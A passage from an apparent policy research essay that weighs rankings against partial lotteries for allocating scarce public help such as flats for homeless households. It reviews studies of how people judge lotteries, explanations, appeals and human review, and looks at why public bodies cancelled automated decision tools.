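Appeals favour people who are confident and well advised. In the city's example, three of the six wrongly ranked households appealed. If those were the three with a support worker, the reserved flats would go to people who already had more help than most. South Africa's online process had a similar effect because it was hardest to use for people without a phone or a reliable connection. Twala dismissed the state's suggestion that rural applicants could borrow a phone from a friend, a relative or their chief.

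A city can reduce this bias by reviewing every file within ten places of the cut-off, whether or not anyone complains, taking appeals by phone or in person, and paying for independent advisers. These measures take staff time and won't completely remove the advantage confident applicants have. But abolishing appeals wouldn't remove it either, because those applicants would still phone their caseworkers, and that kind of influence leaves no record.

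Disclosure can also make a ranking easier to game. If applicants learn that two shelter stays lead to a flat, some will report stays that never happened, or spend nights in a shelter that they could have spent with relatives. The risk is greatest when a letter tells people exactly what would have changed the result. It is lower for facts that a city can verify independently, so the city can be more open about those. A family can exaggerate how often it sleeps in a car more easily than it can invent a hospital admission.

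The city can also show people their own records without publishing every weight in the model, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't require it to hand over the formula. Secrecy offers only partial protection, since a support worker who has seen 50 results can probably guess which answers matter. South Africa's Treasury defended the bank checks as a guard against fraud. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but objected to ones that kept out people entitled to the grant.

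Explanations may also pacify people without giving them power, like the staged hearing MacCoun describes. If a city sent sympathetic letters and invited appeals but reserved no flats, fewer households might look for a lawyer. Officials could then point to the appeals process as a reason not to fix the model, as the South African state did with its bank checks.

The share of appeals that succeed is one way to detect this. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the August hearing, the organisations challenging the grant rules cited a 33 per cent error rate in the database checks and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals. If anything like a third of eligible applicants fail the checks by mistake, far more than one appeal in a hundred should succeed, although a high rejection rate on its own could mean that most appeals are unfounded. Reviewers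 who can't consider new evidence have little chance of finding those mistakes.

The city could publish how many households appealed, how many won and how many of the winners moved into a flat. If reviewers uphold ten appeals a year and none of those households moves into a flat, the mother in the refuge may get an accurate file and an apology, but her right to challenge the ranking hasn't helped her find a home.

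## Whether people accept lotteries more readily than rankings

An official who gives up even 1.7 per cent of a programme's benefit to make refusals easier to accept is assuming that people mind losing a lottery less than losing on a score. Supporters of lotteries expect people to value an equal chance, while supporters of ranking expect them to resent help going to someone who needs it less. In most surveys, the public sides with the supporters of ranking.

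### Tutors for pupils who have fallen behind

In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) presented a hypothetical case to a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents in November 2021. A school district can afford tutors for only 15 per cent of the pupils who have fallen behind. It already has a way of choosing them, but is considering a model, fitted to ten years of school records, that predicts who will have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent read about one of four existing methods, assigned at random, and said whether that method or the model was fairer. Every method used pupils' school records and their families' finances. In the lottery, all pupils were eligible and those in greater need had better odds.

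Eighty-one per cent of parents judged the model fairer than the lottery, and 61 per cent judged it fairer than a simple cut-off based on test scores and family income. Only about 55 per cent chose it over counsellors' judgement, and about the same share chose it over parents' requests.

Views on whether the model was fairer than parents' requests varied with education and politics. Seventy per cent of parents with a degree thought it was, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. So did 62 per cent of liberals and 32 per cent of conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected less-educated parents to distrust requests and counsellors, because schools tend to respond more to confident, better-off families, but those parents rated both methods more highly than graduates did. In every educational and political group, at least 80 per cent thought the model fairer than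 the lottery.

When parents explained their answers, nearly all who mentioned targeting wanted more of it. One worried that "picking a lottery may miss a student that really needs it". Johnson and Zhang cite research on public housing lotteries that found the same objection. Another parent said the model would select the pupils most likely to benefit, although the model in the story predicted only who would repeat the year. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from parents thinking it could predict who would benefit.

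The lottery was also easy to dislike because it could give a tutor to a pupil who was doing fine. In that respect, it was more like the weighted draw among all 80 households than the draw among ranks 11 to 30. A parent who objects to wasting a tutor may not object to a draw between two pupils who need one about equally.

The parents then read that the district had adopted the model and found that it lacked earlier grades for pupils who had moved between districts. It therefore wrongly rated these pupils low-need and never recommended them for a tutor. Many of them came from poorer families. Across the four comparisons, 63 per cent of parents had at first thought the model fairer, but after reading this only 43 per cent said the district should use it. Of those who had favoured the model, 37 per cent now recommended against it. Parents with no more than a high-school education were ten percentage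 points more likely to turn against it than graduates, while political views made no clear difference.

The drop doesn't show that anyone came to prefer the lottery, since the figures combine all four alternatives. The parents also answered a slightly different question the second time, and weren't told of any faults in the other methods. But the 81 per cent figure reflects parents' views of a ranking that works as advertised. Real rankings often have faults like this one, as Wisconsin's did, and a city can't count on keeping them secret.

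### Vaccines for nurses in 14 countries

A second large survey used a case where the candidates' claims were more alike. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2026) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The survey ran from November 2020 to May 2021, when vaccines were scarce in most of these countries. Half the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 they believed would benefit most. Each group rated how appropriate its method was, from 0 to 100.

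| Country | Lottery | Expert committee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 | 7 |
| China | 61 | 69 | 9 |
| United States | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| Australia | 44 | 64 | 20 |
| Canada | 41 | 62 | 22 |
| Brazil | 35 | 59 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 | 31 |
| Italy | 34 | 61 | 27 |
| Russia | 32 | 57 | 25 |
| Spain | 29 | 61 | 32 |
| Uganda | 29 | 59 | 30 |
| Colombia | 29 | 58 | 30 |
| France | 22 | 54 | 32 |
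| Chile | 21 | 51 | 30 |
| All | 37 | 61 | 24 |

The committee scored higher than the lottery in every country, although the gaps in India, China and Uganda were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many countries at once. In most countries the most common rating for the lottery was zero, so many of its opponents felt strongly. Opinion of the lottery also varied about twice as much between countries as opinion of the committee. A finding from American parents may therefore not apply in France or Chile, where a lottery would probably face more resistance.

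Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have implied that the doctors could tell who would benefit most. The committee would have had to make many very close decisions to sort 1,000 nurses, and respondents who knew that might have viewed the lottery more favorably.

But people can dislike a draw even when they see no difference between the candidates. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch university students considered a case with one hospital bed and two patients who would both die without treatment. Most of the students called the patients equally deserving, yet only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin, and the others picked a patient.

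### Choosing between equal odds

Laboratory experiments can separate a dislike of lotteries from a worry about waste, because the experimenter can ensure there is nothing to waste. In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2022) recruited 1,324 people online and offered half of them an extra $1.60. Participants voted on how to decide who got it. One option was always a lottery, a bet on whether the digits in the next day's draw of a public lottery would be odd or even.

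In one version, the alternative to the lottery matched each person's five rock-paper-scissors moves, fixed in advance, against everyone else's. In another, people guessed which painting in each of five pairs one of the experimenters preferred. In a third, an obscure formula ranked people by the digits of a clock time. All of these were as unpredictable as the lottery, and participants' predictions of how well they would do were unrelated to how well they did.

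Even so, 61 per cent voted for rock-paper-scissors or the paintings over the lottery. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because only about half the participants expected to do better under the alternative. The obscure formula got 43 per cent, so people seemed to want something that looked like a reason, not just to avoid chance. The distinction was less clear when the experiment was repeated in 2023 with 577 Americans. *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2024) reports that 78 per cent of them chose rock-paper-scissors over the lottery, but 56 per cent chose even the formula.

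Some people will accept worse odds to avoid a coin toss. In a pilot study reported in *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems*, Bouacida and Foucart (2020) told some participants their exact chance of winning at rock-paper-scissors. Of those whose chance was below one-half, 58 per cent still preferred the game to a fair coin.

People may like a procedure more when they take part in it. In one version of the main experiment, participants chose their moves in rock-paper-scissors before learning that the worst-performing half would get the money. The game was as popular as before, although Bouacida and Foucart acknowledge that people may have overlooked such a strange rule. Letting people choose their own odd and even numbers also raised the lottery's share of the vote from 39 to 50 per cent.

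A city could use this finding without losing accuracy by letting each household in a draw pick its own number. This would also fit the coin-toss experiments, in which losers minded less if they had flipped the coin themselves. Picking a number is just for show, since it makes the draw seem fairer without changing anyone's odds. It seems harmless as long as officials don't suggest the choice matters, and it is far less objectionable than a hearing whose outcome is already decided.

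Other laboratory work is more favorable to lotteries. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures*, studied games in which one player makes a proposal and another accepts or rejects it. Players in such games often reject an unequal split even though doing so costs them money. They responded to a proposed unbiased draw much as they did to an equal split, even though a draw leaves one person better off. They also accepted an unequal result more readily if it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one.

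These results are consistent with each other if people judge a lottery against the alternative. In the games that Bolton and colleagues ran, the alternative to an unbiased draw was a result that favoured one player, and neither player had a need that the draw ignored. In the tutoring survey, the lottery replaced a method that seemed to find the pupils who needed help. On this explanation, applicants would welcome a housing lottery most where they suspect favouritism and least where they trust the score. The preference for unbiased draws also suggests that applicants who disagree with the weights in a weighted lottery may see it as rigged, though none of these experiments tested that.

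In all of Bouacida and Foucart's experiments, people voted before they knew whether they had won. The stakes were a dollar or two. The experiments are good evidence of which procedure people would choose, but little evidence of how a family reacts to being refused help.

### Researchers who applied for grants by lottery

Some research funders have awarded grants by lottery, and some have asked applicants about it. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Three reviewers read each anonymous application, which enters the draw if at least two think it viable and potentially transformative. The council tells applicants who lose the draw that their project was "fundable but not funded".

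Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants, and 126 of 325 replied. Overall, 63 per cent found the lottery acceptable for these grants. The first row below covers the 2019 applicants, who answered before they knew their results. Its figures are the totals minus the earlier applicants' answers.

| Applicant's result | Found the lottery acceptable |
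|---|---|
| Not yet known | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Won the draw | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Lost the draw | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Rejected by the reviewers | 21 of 48 (44%) |

This looks like the outcome favourability effect, since winners approved far more often than people whom the reviewers had rejected. The effect may be even stronger than it appears in the table, because 61 per cent of winners replied but only 24 per cent of rejected applicants did, and the angriest may not have replied. The opinions of those who lost the draw matter most here, but there were only five of them. No one surveyed a similar group of applicants rejected under a ranking, so even a larger sample of people who lost the draw would not have shown which rule losers minded less.

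The applicants' comments are more useful. Several accepted the draw only because reviewers had first removed the weaker projects. Forty per cent favoured extending lotteries to other grants and 37 per cent opposed it. Ten people who had been in a draw themselves separately suggested funding the outstanding applications outright and drawing lots among the rest, which is the partial lottery from the city's example.

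Since the British Academy began drawing lots in 2022 among applications that meet its quality standard, the number of applications has risen by about 70 per cent, to over 1,100 in a round. This is stronger evidence of acceptance than a favourable answer in a survey, because people who find a rule intolerable can choose not to apply. But there is no comparison group, and some of the new applicants may have applied because they thought their odds had improved.

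The academy also reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of award holders. Their share of awards stayed two points below their share of applications, so the gain came from a change in who applied. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding* reports that, before the trial, an analysis of earlier rounds found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by ethnicity, gender or institution. However, interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest that the draw also helped directly. Non-white researchers rose from 25 to 35 per cent of applications and from 19 to 34 per cent of awards.

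Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that early-career researchers who lost the draw felt more comfortable reporting back to their universities, because they could say they had passed the quality test. This is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in defending the trial. It may not carry over to housing, because a homeless family gains little from being able to say that it qualified for a flat. Not everyone in universities liked the idea either. One reader commented that it was "making a mockery" of applicants' hard work.

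A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching selects applicants by lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received about 6,000 outlines, drew 500, and invited full proposals only from those for reviewers to judge. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost 68 per cent less than reviewing full proposals from everyone. They surveyed applicants before the draw, and about half preferred the new system to ordinary review. Only 35 per cent thought it was fairer, but 84 per cent preferred it for the amount of work involved.

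So people can accept a lottery they consider less fair if it saves them enough trouble. This might apply to homelessness services, where a draw held before the assessment would spare most applicants an hour of intrusive questions. But the city would then be choosing without the information the assessment could provide, so it would lose about as much as it does from an even draw among all 80 households.

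Other funders' reports add little about applicants who lost. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss National Science Foundation panels used lots for 8 of 134 applications, and that some panel members had reservations which eased over time. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, let a jury choose 15 to 20 favourites and then entered all eligible projects, including the favourites, into a draw for further grants. According to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020), the vast majority of the foundation's grant winners supported the lottery, which is unsurprising given that they had received funding.

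### Medicines and school places

Just before Christmas 2021, UPMC, a hospital system based in Pittsburgh, had too little Evusheld, an antibody drug that protected vulnerable patients from COVID-19, so it held a weighted lottery. Patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, those ranked 80 or higher on a 100-point index, were entered twice, according to Business Journal Daily's *Study*. Medical Xpress' *Health system program improves equity in allocation of scarce medication* (2023) reports that the lottery ended after several weeks, when there was enough of the drug for every qualifying patient who wanted it.

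*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports that the double entry made patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods more likely to win the drug and to receive it. It also allocated more of the drug to Black patients than an unweighted draw would have. But Black patients who won were less likely than other winners to receive the drug, a gap that a city would miss if it judged its lottery by who won. The study's main findings concern who got the drug, so they don't show how the patients who lost felt about the lottery.

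One study does compare how people behave after different rules have passed them over. Thomas and colleagues cite work by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues on people who were ineligible for a vaccine at first but could have it later. They were 22 per cent more likely to refuse the later offer if the first doses had gone out by lottery than if the method was unspecified. They were even more likely to refuse if the doses had gone first to high-risk people or to areas with more infections.

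This is the best evidence here that losing to a priority rule does more damage than losing a draw. Resentment could explain it, but people who learn that others came first because they were at higher risk may also reasonably conclude that they can do without the vaccine. Similarly, a family ranked 45th for housing might decide that it can't be in much need and not apply again. That would look like acceptance in a count of complaints, but it might leave the family worse off.

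Lotteries for school and university places have attracted more public anger. In French-speaking Belgium, parents and the press nicknamed a 2009 scheme for oversubscribed secondary schools the "lottery law", and it lasted a year. France used lots to break ties for university places until 2018, then switched to a system with many more criteria. Bouacida and Foucart note that universities there don't disclose how they rank students, so the new system is less transparent than the draw.

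When Brighton and Hove in England introduced a draw to break ties between applicants to the same school, the Conservative politician Michael Gove objected to deciding children's fates by "the spin of the roulette wheel". His party's 2017 manifesto promised never to introduce a mandatory school lottery. Some English cities still use lots as a last resort.

The Netherlands long admitted medical students through a lottery that gave applicants with better school grades better odds. It then abolished the lottery and had universities select students instead, but later allowed universities to draw lots again.

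These episodes show that a lottery can lose politicians support, which matters for how long a programme survives. They are weaker evidence of what losers think, because newspapers and parties may object on behalf of families who never entered a draw. Rankings cause political trouble too, and we can't tell from a list of abandoned lotteries which rule causes more. School places also differ from flats for homeless people in that the parents of children likely to lose out are numerous and vote.

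### The experiment that would settle it

None of this evidence compares people who lost under a ranking with similar people who lost under a partial lottery near the cut-off. A group of cities could make that comparison by scoring applicants in the same way and randomly assigning each round of flats to either the full ranking or the partial lottery, in which applicants ranked 11 to 30 enter a draw for ten flats.

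The fairest comparison is between households ranked 21 to 30 that are refused under each rule. They have similar prospects and the same result, so a difference in their reactions should come from the rule, provided their letters are equally informative. A household that loses a draw learns that it came close, so households refused by the ranking should be told that they came close too. Otherwise, the news of a near miss might explain any difference. Researchers should record whether households reapply, complain and accept later offers, and how fair they say the rule was.

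Each round produces ten refused households in that band under the ranking and about five under the lottery. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent, the cities would need about 58 rounds under each rule, even if every household replied and the rounds were otherwise alike. That is over 9,000 applicants, which is feasible for a national programme but not for one city.

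The researchers should also question the households ranked 11 to 20. About five of them lose in each lottery round although the ranking would have housed them all, and if they find out, they may be angrier than anyone. The households ranked 31 to 80, which never enter the draw, matter even more because they make up 50 of the 60 refusals under either rule. If their opinion of the system stays the same, a ten-point rise in acceptance among the ten households that lose the draw would raise acceptance among all 60 refused households by less than two points.

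## Whether explanation and appeal change the reaction of people ranked low

A city can explain its decision to all 60 refused households and let them appeal, whereas a lottery near the cut-off would include only ten of them. If explanation and appeal made refusals as acceptable as a lottery would, the city would have little reason to hold a lottery for that purpose.

Ordinary surveys can't easily show whether explanation and appeal change how people ranked low react, because people tend to judge a procedure as fairer when it gives them a good result (the outcome favourability effect). An experiment can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the result by assigning results at random and varying the procedure independently of them.

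### How much failing lowers a rating

Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu ran such an experiment for *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, with 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who got its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. They submitted their worker IDs and were then told whether they had passed or failed. The researchers assigned the results at random and revealed this at the end.

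Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they failed. Some workers also saw figures showing that the algorithm made far more mistakes about certain groups, with error rates of 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men. Seeing these figures lowered ratings by only 0.40 points.

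The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the organisation published details of it, and whether staff reviewed each decision. Together these features explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

The comparison may understate the effect of procedure. In the more open version, workers read that details were available on the web, but they were not told why they had failed and could not appeal. They were weighing a personal setback against a few sentences about how an organisation worked.

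A city also needs to know how much a better procedure changes the ratings given by people ranked low. In the experiment, staff review seemed to improve ratings less among workers who failed than among those who passed. This is discouraging, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Explaining a refusal

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) looked only at fictional cases with bad outcomes, such as an algorithm denying someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance. It compared four ways of explaining a decision: listing how much each factor counted, stating what would have changed the result, describing a similar past case, and giving statistics for people of the same age, sex or income.

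In one online study, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. In another, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. The style mattered mainly when people could compare several. The first study is closer to the position of a refused household, which gets only one letter. But it had 65 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

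Interviews with 19 people suggest why a clear explanation may not help. In one case, an insurer refused a driver called Sarah its lowest price and told her that Claire, a customer with a similar record, had later had an accident. Sarah could understand this explanation and still object to paying more because of Claire's accident. Several participants objected to any judgement based on what other people had done, however good the statistics. The researchers dropped a set of cases about airline passengers who lost their seats on overbooked flights. Almost everyone interviewed thought these decisions very unfair, so the researchers couldn't use the cases to test whether one explanation worked better than another.

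In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked 71 people in 23 small groups to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which the participants then kept. Everyone assigned points to the items they wanted, and a website called Spliddit used the points to work out a division. Participants rated the division's fairness three times: when they first saw it, after learning how the algorithm worked and how everyone had assigned their points, and after a chance to change the result as a group.

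The explanation made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Some had felt sorry for a companion who got an unappealing item, then saw that the companion had wanted it. Others had been content until they saw that someone else had done much better, or that the algorithm followed a principle they disagreed with.

Once people could see how their own points had led to the result, some stopped blaming the algorithm. One said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Similarly, if a housing letter listed a mother's answers to the questionnaire, she might conclude that she had filled it in badly and complain less, and the city might take her silence for acceptance. Some participants also found it hard to say they were unhappy when the figures showed that they had done well, so an explanation full of numbers could discourage justified appeals.

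The chance to change the result had a more consistent effect. Every group thought the division was fair afterwards, although only about a fifth of the groups changed anything. Some participants tried other divisions, found none that was better, and accepted the original more readily. But all the groups went through the three stages in the same order, and in the last stage participants also talked to the other people involved, so Lee and colleagues can't separate the effect of control from the effect of the conversation.

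That kind of control is harder to offer in housing. People like different snacks, so a swap can please both sides, but all 80 households want a flat. A city could still show refused households that moving them up the list would cause another household to lose its place. That might make the shortage easier to understand, but it wouldn't give anyone control.

### When an explanation makes things worse

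The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Lee and colleagues describe a study by René Kizilcec of students whose grades an algorithm had calculated from marks given by other students. Explaining how the algorithm worked increased trust, but also showing the original marks and the adjustments reduced trust among students who hadn't received the grade they expected. A refused household is in a similar position, so it might respond better to a letter explaining the city's method than to one that also gives its score, although it needs the second letter to find a mistake.

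Openness can even count against an organisation when it reveals nothing new. Every worker in the Mechanical Turk experiment saw the algorithm's error rates, yet bias lowered the algorithm's ratings by about half a point more when the organisation published details of its system than when it published nothing. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to nearly a full point. Perhaps people are harder on an organisation that invites scrutiny but has still left the bias in place.

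Background information can also lower fairness ratings without any change to the procedure. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants who read that hiring decisions were unjust to marginalised groups rated the fairness of hiring procedures 0.29 points lower than participants who hadn't read this. The evidence is weak because the statement had no detectable effect on three other measures of fairness, but it is consistent with the finding that American parents turned against a tutoring model after hearing about gaps in its data.

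In all these cases, people may have been right to lower their ratings. A household that learns the city counts refuge stays but misses some has good reason to think less of the ranking. If a city judged its letters by the ratings they produced, it would have a reason to leave that information out.

### A right to appeal

The best evidence for appeals comes from Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional applicant it had refused a loan. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked cases the algorithm was unsure about, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

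Explanations made people think that Kim had been better informed, which confirmed an earlier result by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues. The right to appeal made people think the procedure was fairer. Checks by an employee made no detectable difference to how fair people thought the procedure was, and there was moderate evidence that they had no effect. Participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when an employee was involved.

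Some participants read that Kim could object and send new information to the same system. Others read that Kim could ask a different person to decide again using the original information. Both appeals raised ratings of the procedure by about the same amount, so these ratings don't help a city choose between them. The choice would matter a great deal to the mother whose refuge stays are missing from the city's records, because only the first appeal would let her add them.

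Even with an appeal, people didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send new information and −0.65 if a different person would review the decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below zero. In separate interviews by Yurrita and her co-authors about contesting public bodies' AI decisions, 21 people with experience of renting out their homes said they wanted help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible, none of which a form with a deadline provides.

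Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant so that participants' own wins and losses wouldn't affect their answers. The experiment therefore shows how onlookers judge a refusal, but not how the person refused would judge it. The paper also cites an earlier study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs tested made the people affected think a decision was fairer.

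A more important limitation for the city is that participants gave their ratings before Kim had appealed, so they were judging only the promise of an appeal. A system like South Africa's grant appeals, with its reported 99 per cent rejection rate, could have received the same ratings. In the earlier city example, 21 households appealed and 18 lost. Those 18 would have been refused twice, and the study can't show whether the second refusal would make them angrier.

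### A person in the loop

Many officials' first instinct is to add a human check. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested several amounts of human involvement on 1,598 Americans. Each participant read about one procedure, without learning what it had decided, in three settings: police searches, school admissions and placing refugees in towns where they were likely to find work.

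| Who decides | Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| A person, who always analyses the case as well as seeing the algorithm's assessment | 5.20 |
| A person alone | 4.89 |
| Usually the algorithm, though a person sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

People preferred the full combination partly because they thought it was more accurate. Their dislike of the algorithm alone remained after the researchers controlled for perceived accuracy, so it had some other source. How much people preferred human deciders to the algorithm also depended on the setting. For police searches, an officer alone and an algorithm alone scored almost the same (4.51 and 4.50), but for school admissions a board of people scored 5.15 and the algorithm 4.70. A city whose applicants distrust its caseworkers may therefore gain little by putting a caseworker in charge.

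These results look more favourable to human involvement than those of the other two experiments. The gap between the algorithm alone and the full combination was 0.56 points, while the Mechanical Turk workers rated a system with staff review only 0.09 points higher, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.31. The studies asked different questions about different decisions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the results may differ because human review appeals more to people with nothing at stake than to people who have just failed.

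The third row of the table should worry anyone who wants to use ratings to design a procedure. Adding an official who only sometimes looks at a case was enough to raise the rating to that of a decision made entirely by a person, even though that official would change nothing for most applicants.

### Who gets the help

In spring 2021, when Germany was still rationing COVID-19 vaccines, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) surveyed 1,602 Germans. Participants read that either an algorithm or the country's expert vaccination commission had decided to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. Both groups faced a high risk of infection, but most participants wanted teachers to have priority and few wanted prisoners to.

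Putting prisoners first for vaccines lowered the decision's perceived legitimacy by 0.66 points on a five-point scale. The drop was about the same whether an algorithm or the commission had decided. People who trusted AI in general were more willing to see it used to distribute vaccines, but trusting the decision-maker did not reduce the drop in legitimacy.

This is a loose version of legitimacy in the sociological sense. Lünich and Kieslich asked whether people accepted and recognised the decision, but also whether they agreed with it and were satisfied with it. A person can disagree with a decision and still think the authority had the right to make it, so a measure that separated agreement from legitimacy might have shown a smaller effect.

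The result is still bad for Household A, the man with a serious addiction who ranks first by risk. Lünich and Kieslich cite studies in which people would give less medical treatment to smokers and heavy drinkers. If the public feels the same way about who should get flats, a ranking that favours people like him will look less legitimate, however carefully the city explains it.

The table compares the main effects as a share of each scale's full range. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

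| Change | Setting | Change in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing instead of passing | Mechanical Turk qualification | −1.04 | 17% |
| Prisoners first instead of teachers | Vaccines | −0.66 | 17% |
| Much higher error rates for some groups | Mechanical Turk qualification | −0.40 | 7% |
| A person always analyses the case, instead of the algorithm alone | Three public services | +0.56 | 9% |
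| Staff review each decision | Mechanical Turk qualification | +0.09 (could be chance) | 2% |
| A right to appeal (rating of voice only) | Fictional loan | +1.03 to +1.19 | 17–20% |

Appeals are the only procedural change here with an effect as large as that of winning or losing, and only on a narrow question answered by onlookers. This makes appeals more promising than a token human check, but it doesn't show how a refused family will react.

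### Why ratings are a poor target

Suppose the city told its housing department to raise the average fairness rating that applicants give. If losing lowers ratings as much as it did on Mechanical Turk, doubling the number of flats to 40 would raise the average by about 0.26 points, only because 20 more households would get one. That would be welcome, but the higher rating wouldn't show whether the procedure was any fairer.

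Without more flats, the department would find easier ways to improve its fairness ratings. It could stop publishing details of a skewed model, announce an appeals process without reserving any flats for it, or have an official look at an occasional file. It could also move sympathetic families up the list and men like Household A down. Based on these experiments, each change might improve the ratings, but none would make the procedure fairer, and the last would take flats from people with strong claims.

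Real improvements can also go unnoticed. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which people thought the results of complex allocation methods were no fairer than those of simple ones such as taking turns. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) suggests a reason that has yet to be tested: people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. If so, correcting a model's skew might not improve its reputation among applicants who never knew about the skew, or who still believe that caseworkers choose their favourites.

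Ratings are still worth collecting. People gave lower ratings to the algorithm with unequal error rates, so a sudden fall in ratings among refused households could alert a city to a real fault. The city should then look for the cause before trying to raise the ratings.

### Following people who were refused

None of these experiments followed people who had been denied help they had applied for and badly needed. The Mechanical Turk workers came closest, but they believed for only a few minutes that they had lost a qualification. Ratings given within minutes also can't show whether people appeal, apply again or accept a later offer.

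A city could learn more by randomly varying its refusal letters. One letter would give only the result. Another would add the reasons and the household's own record. A third would be as long and as kind as the second but contain no more information than the first, so that researchers could separate the effect of content from that of tone. All households would have the same right to appeal, because the city could hardly justify withholding it from some at random. To test the effect of appeals, a group of cities could introduce them at different times.

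This would be easier than testing a lottery against a ranking, because a city can assign letters household by household instead of changing the rule for a whole round. If ratings varied as much as they did on Mechanical Turk, detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two letters would take about 400 refused households per letter. Testing three letters would take 1,200 households, or 20 rounds of 60 refusals, even if everyone replied. Researchers would then need to follow the households for at least a year and record who appealed, who won, who moved into a flat, who applied again, and how much they trusted the city.

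If refused households behaved much the same whichever letter they got, and appeals corrected few errors, the city should follow the ranking and spend the money on flats. If informed households found real mistakes and remained willing to deal with the city even after losing an appeal, the case for explanation and appeal would be stronger. The ranking would then keep its accuracy, and a lottery would add little. If being given personal reasons made a refusal hurt more, while people who lost a draw near the cut-off kept applying, a partial lottery would be worth the small loss of accuracy. If the households that best understood the ranking objected most to being scored at all, better letters wouldn't help, and the city would have a reason to try broad published categories instead.

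The most awkward result might be that the third letter, which offers kind words but no information, satisfies people as well as a full explanation does. The department would then be tempted to send that letter instead, and the city would have to justify giving people their records by the number of errors they found in them.

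## Why public bodies abandoned ranking and risk tools

Survey answers are easy to give, but a public body that drops a ranking or risk tool has acted on somebody's objection. If public bodies often dropped accurate tools because people found the procedure unfair, a city would have good reason to give up some accuracy to keep its programme running. If they dropped most tools for being inaccurate, predicting the wrong thing or breaking the law, a more acceptable procedure would not have kept those tools in use.

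### Two collections of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. In 2020 the research group Data Justice Lab, working with the foundation Carnegie UK, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. The group then summarised each case and counted the factors behind each decision.

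| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
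| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

The factor counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, so they can't isolate a single cause. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, followed by protest. The table doesn't separate protests against faulty systems from protests against sound ones, and it also counts a campaign group's research into errors as protest, so it can't show how often people rejected a correct result.

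Most of the 61 systems also had purposes other than allocating help. Thirty-two were in policing and justice, including 17 that involved facial recognition. Another 12 were in welfare, mostly to detect fraud. People in a housing queue want the system to select them, while people generally don't want to be flagged for fraud.

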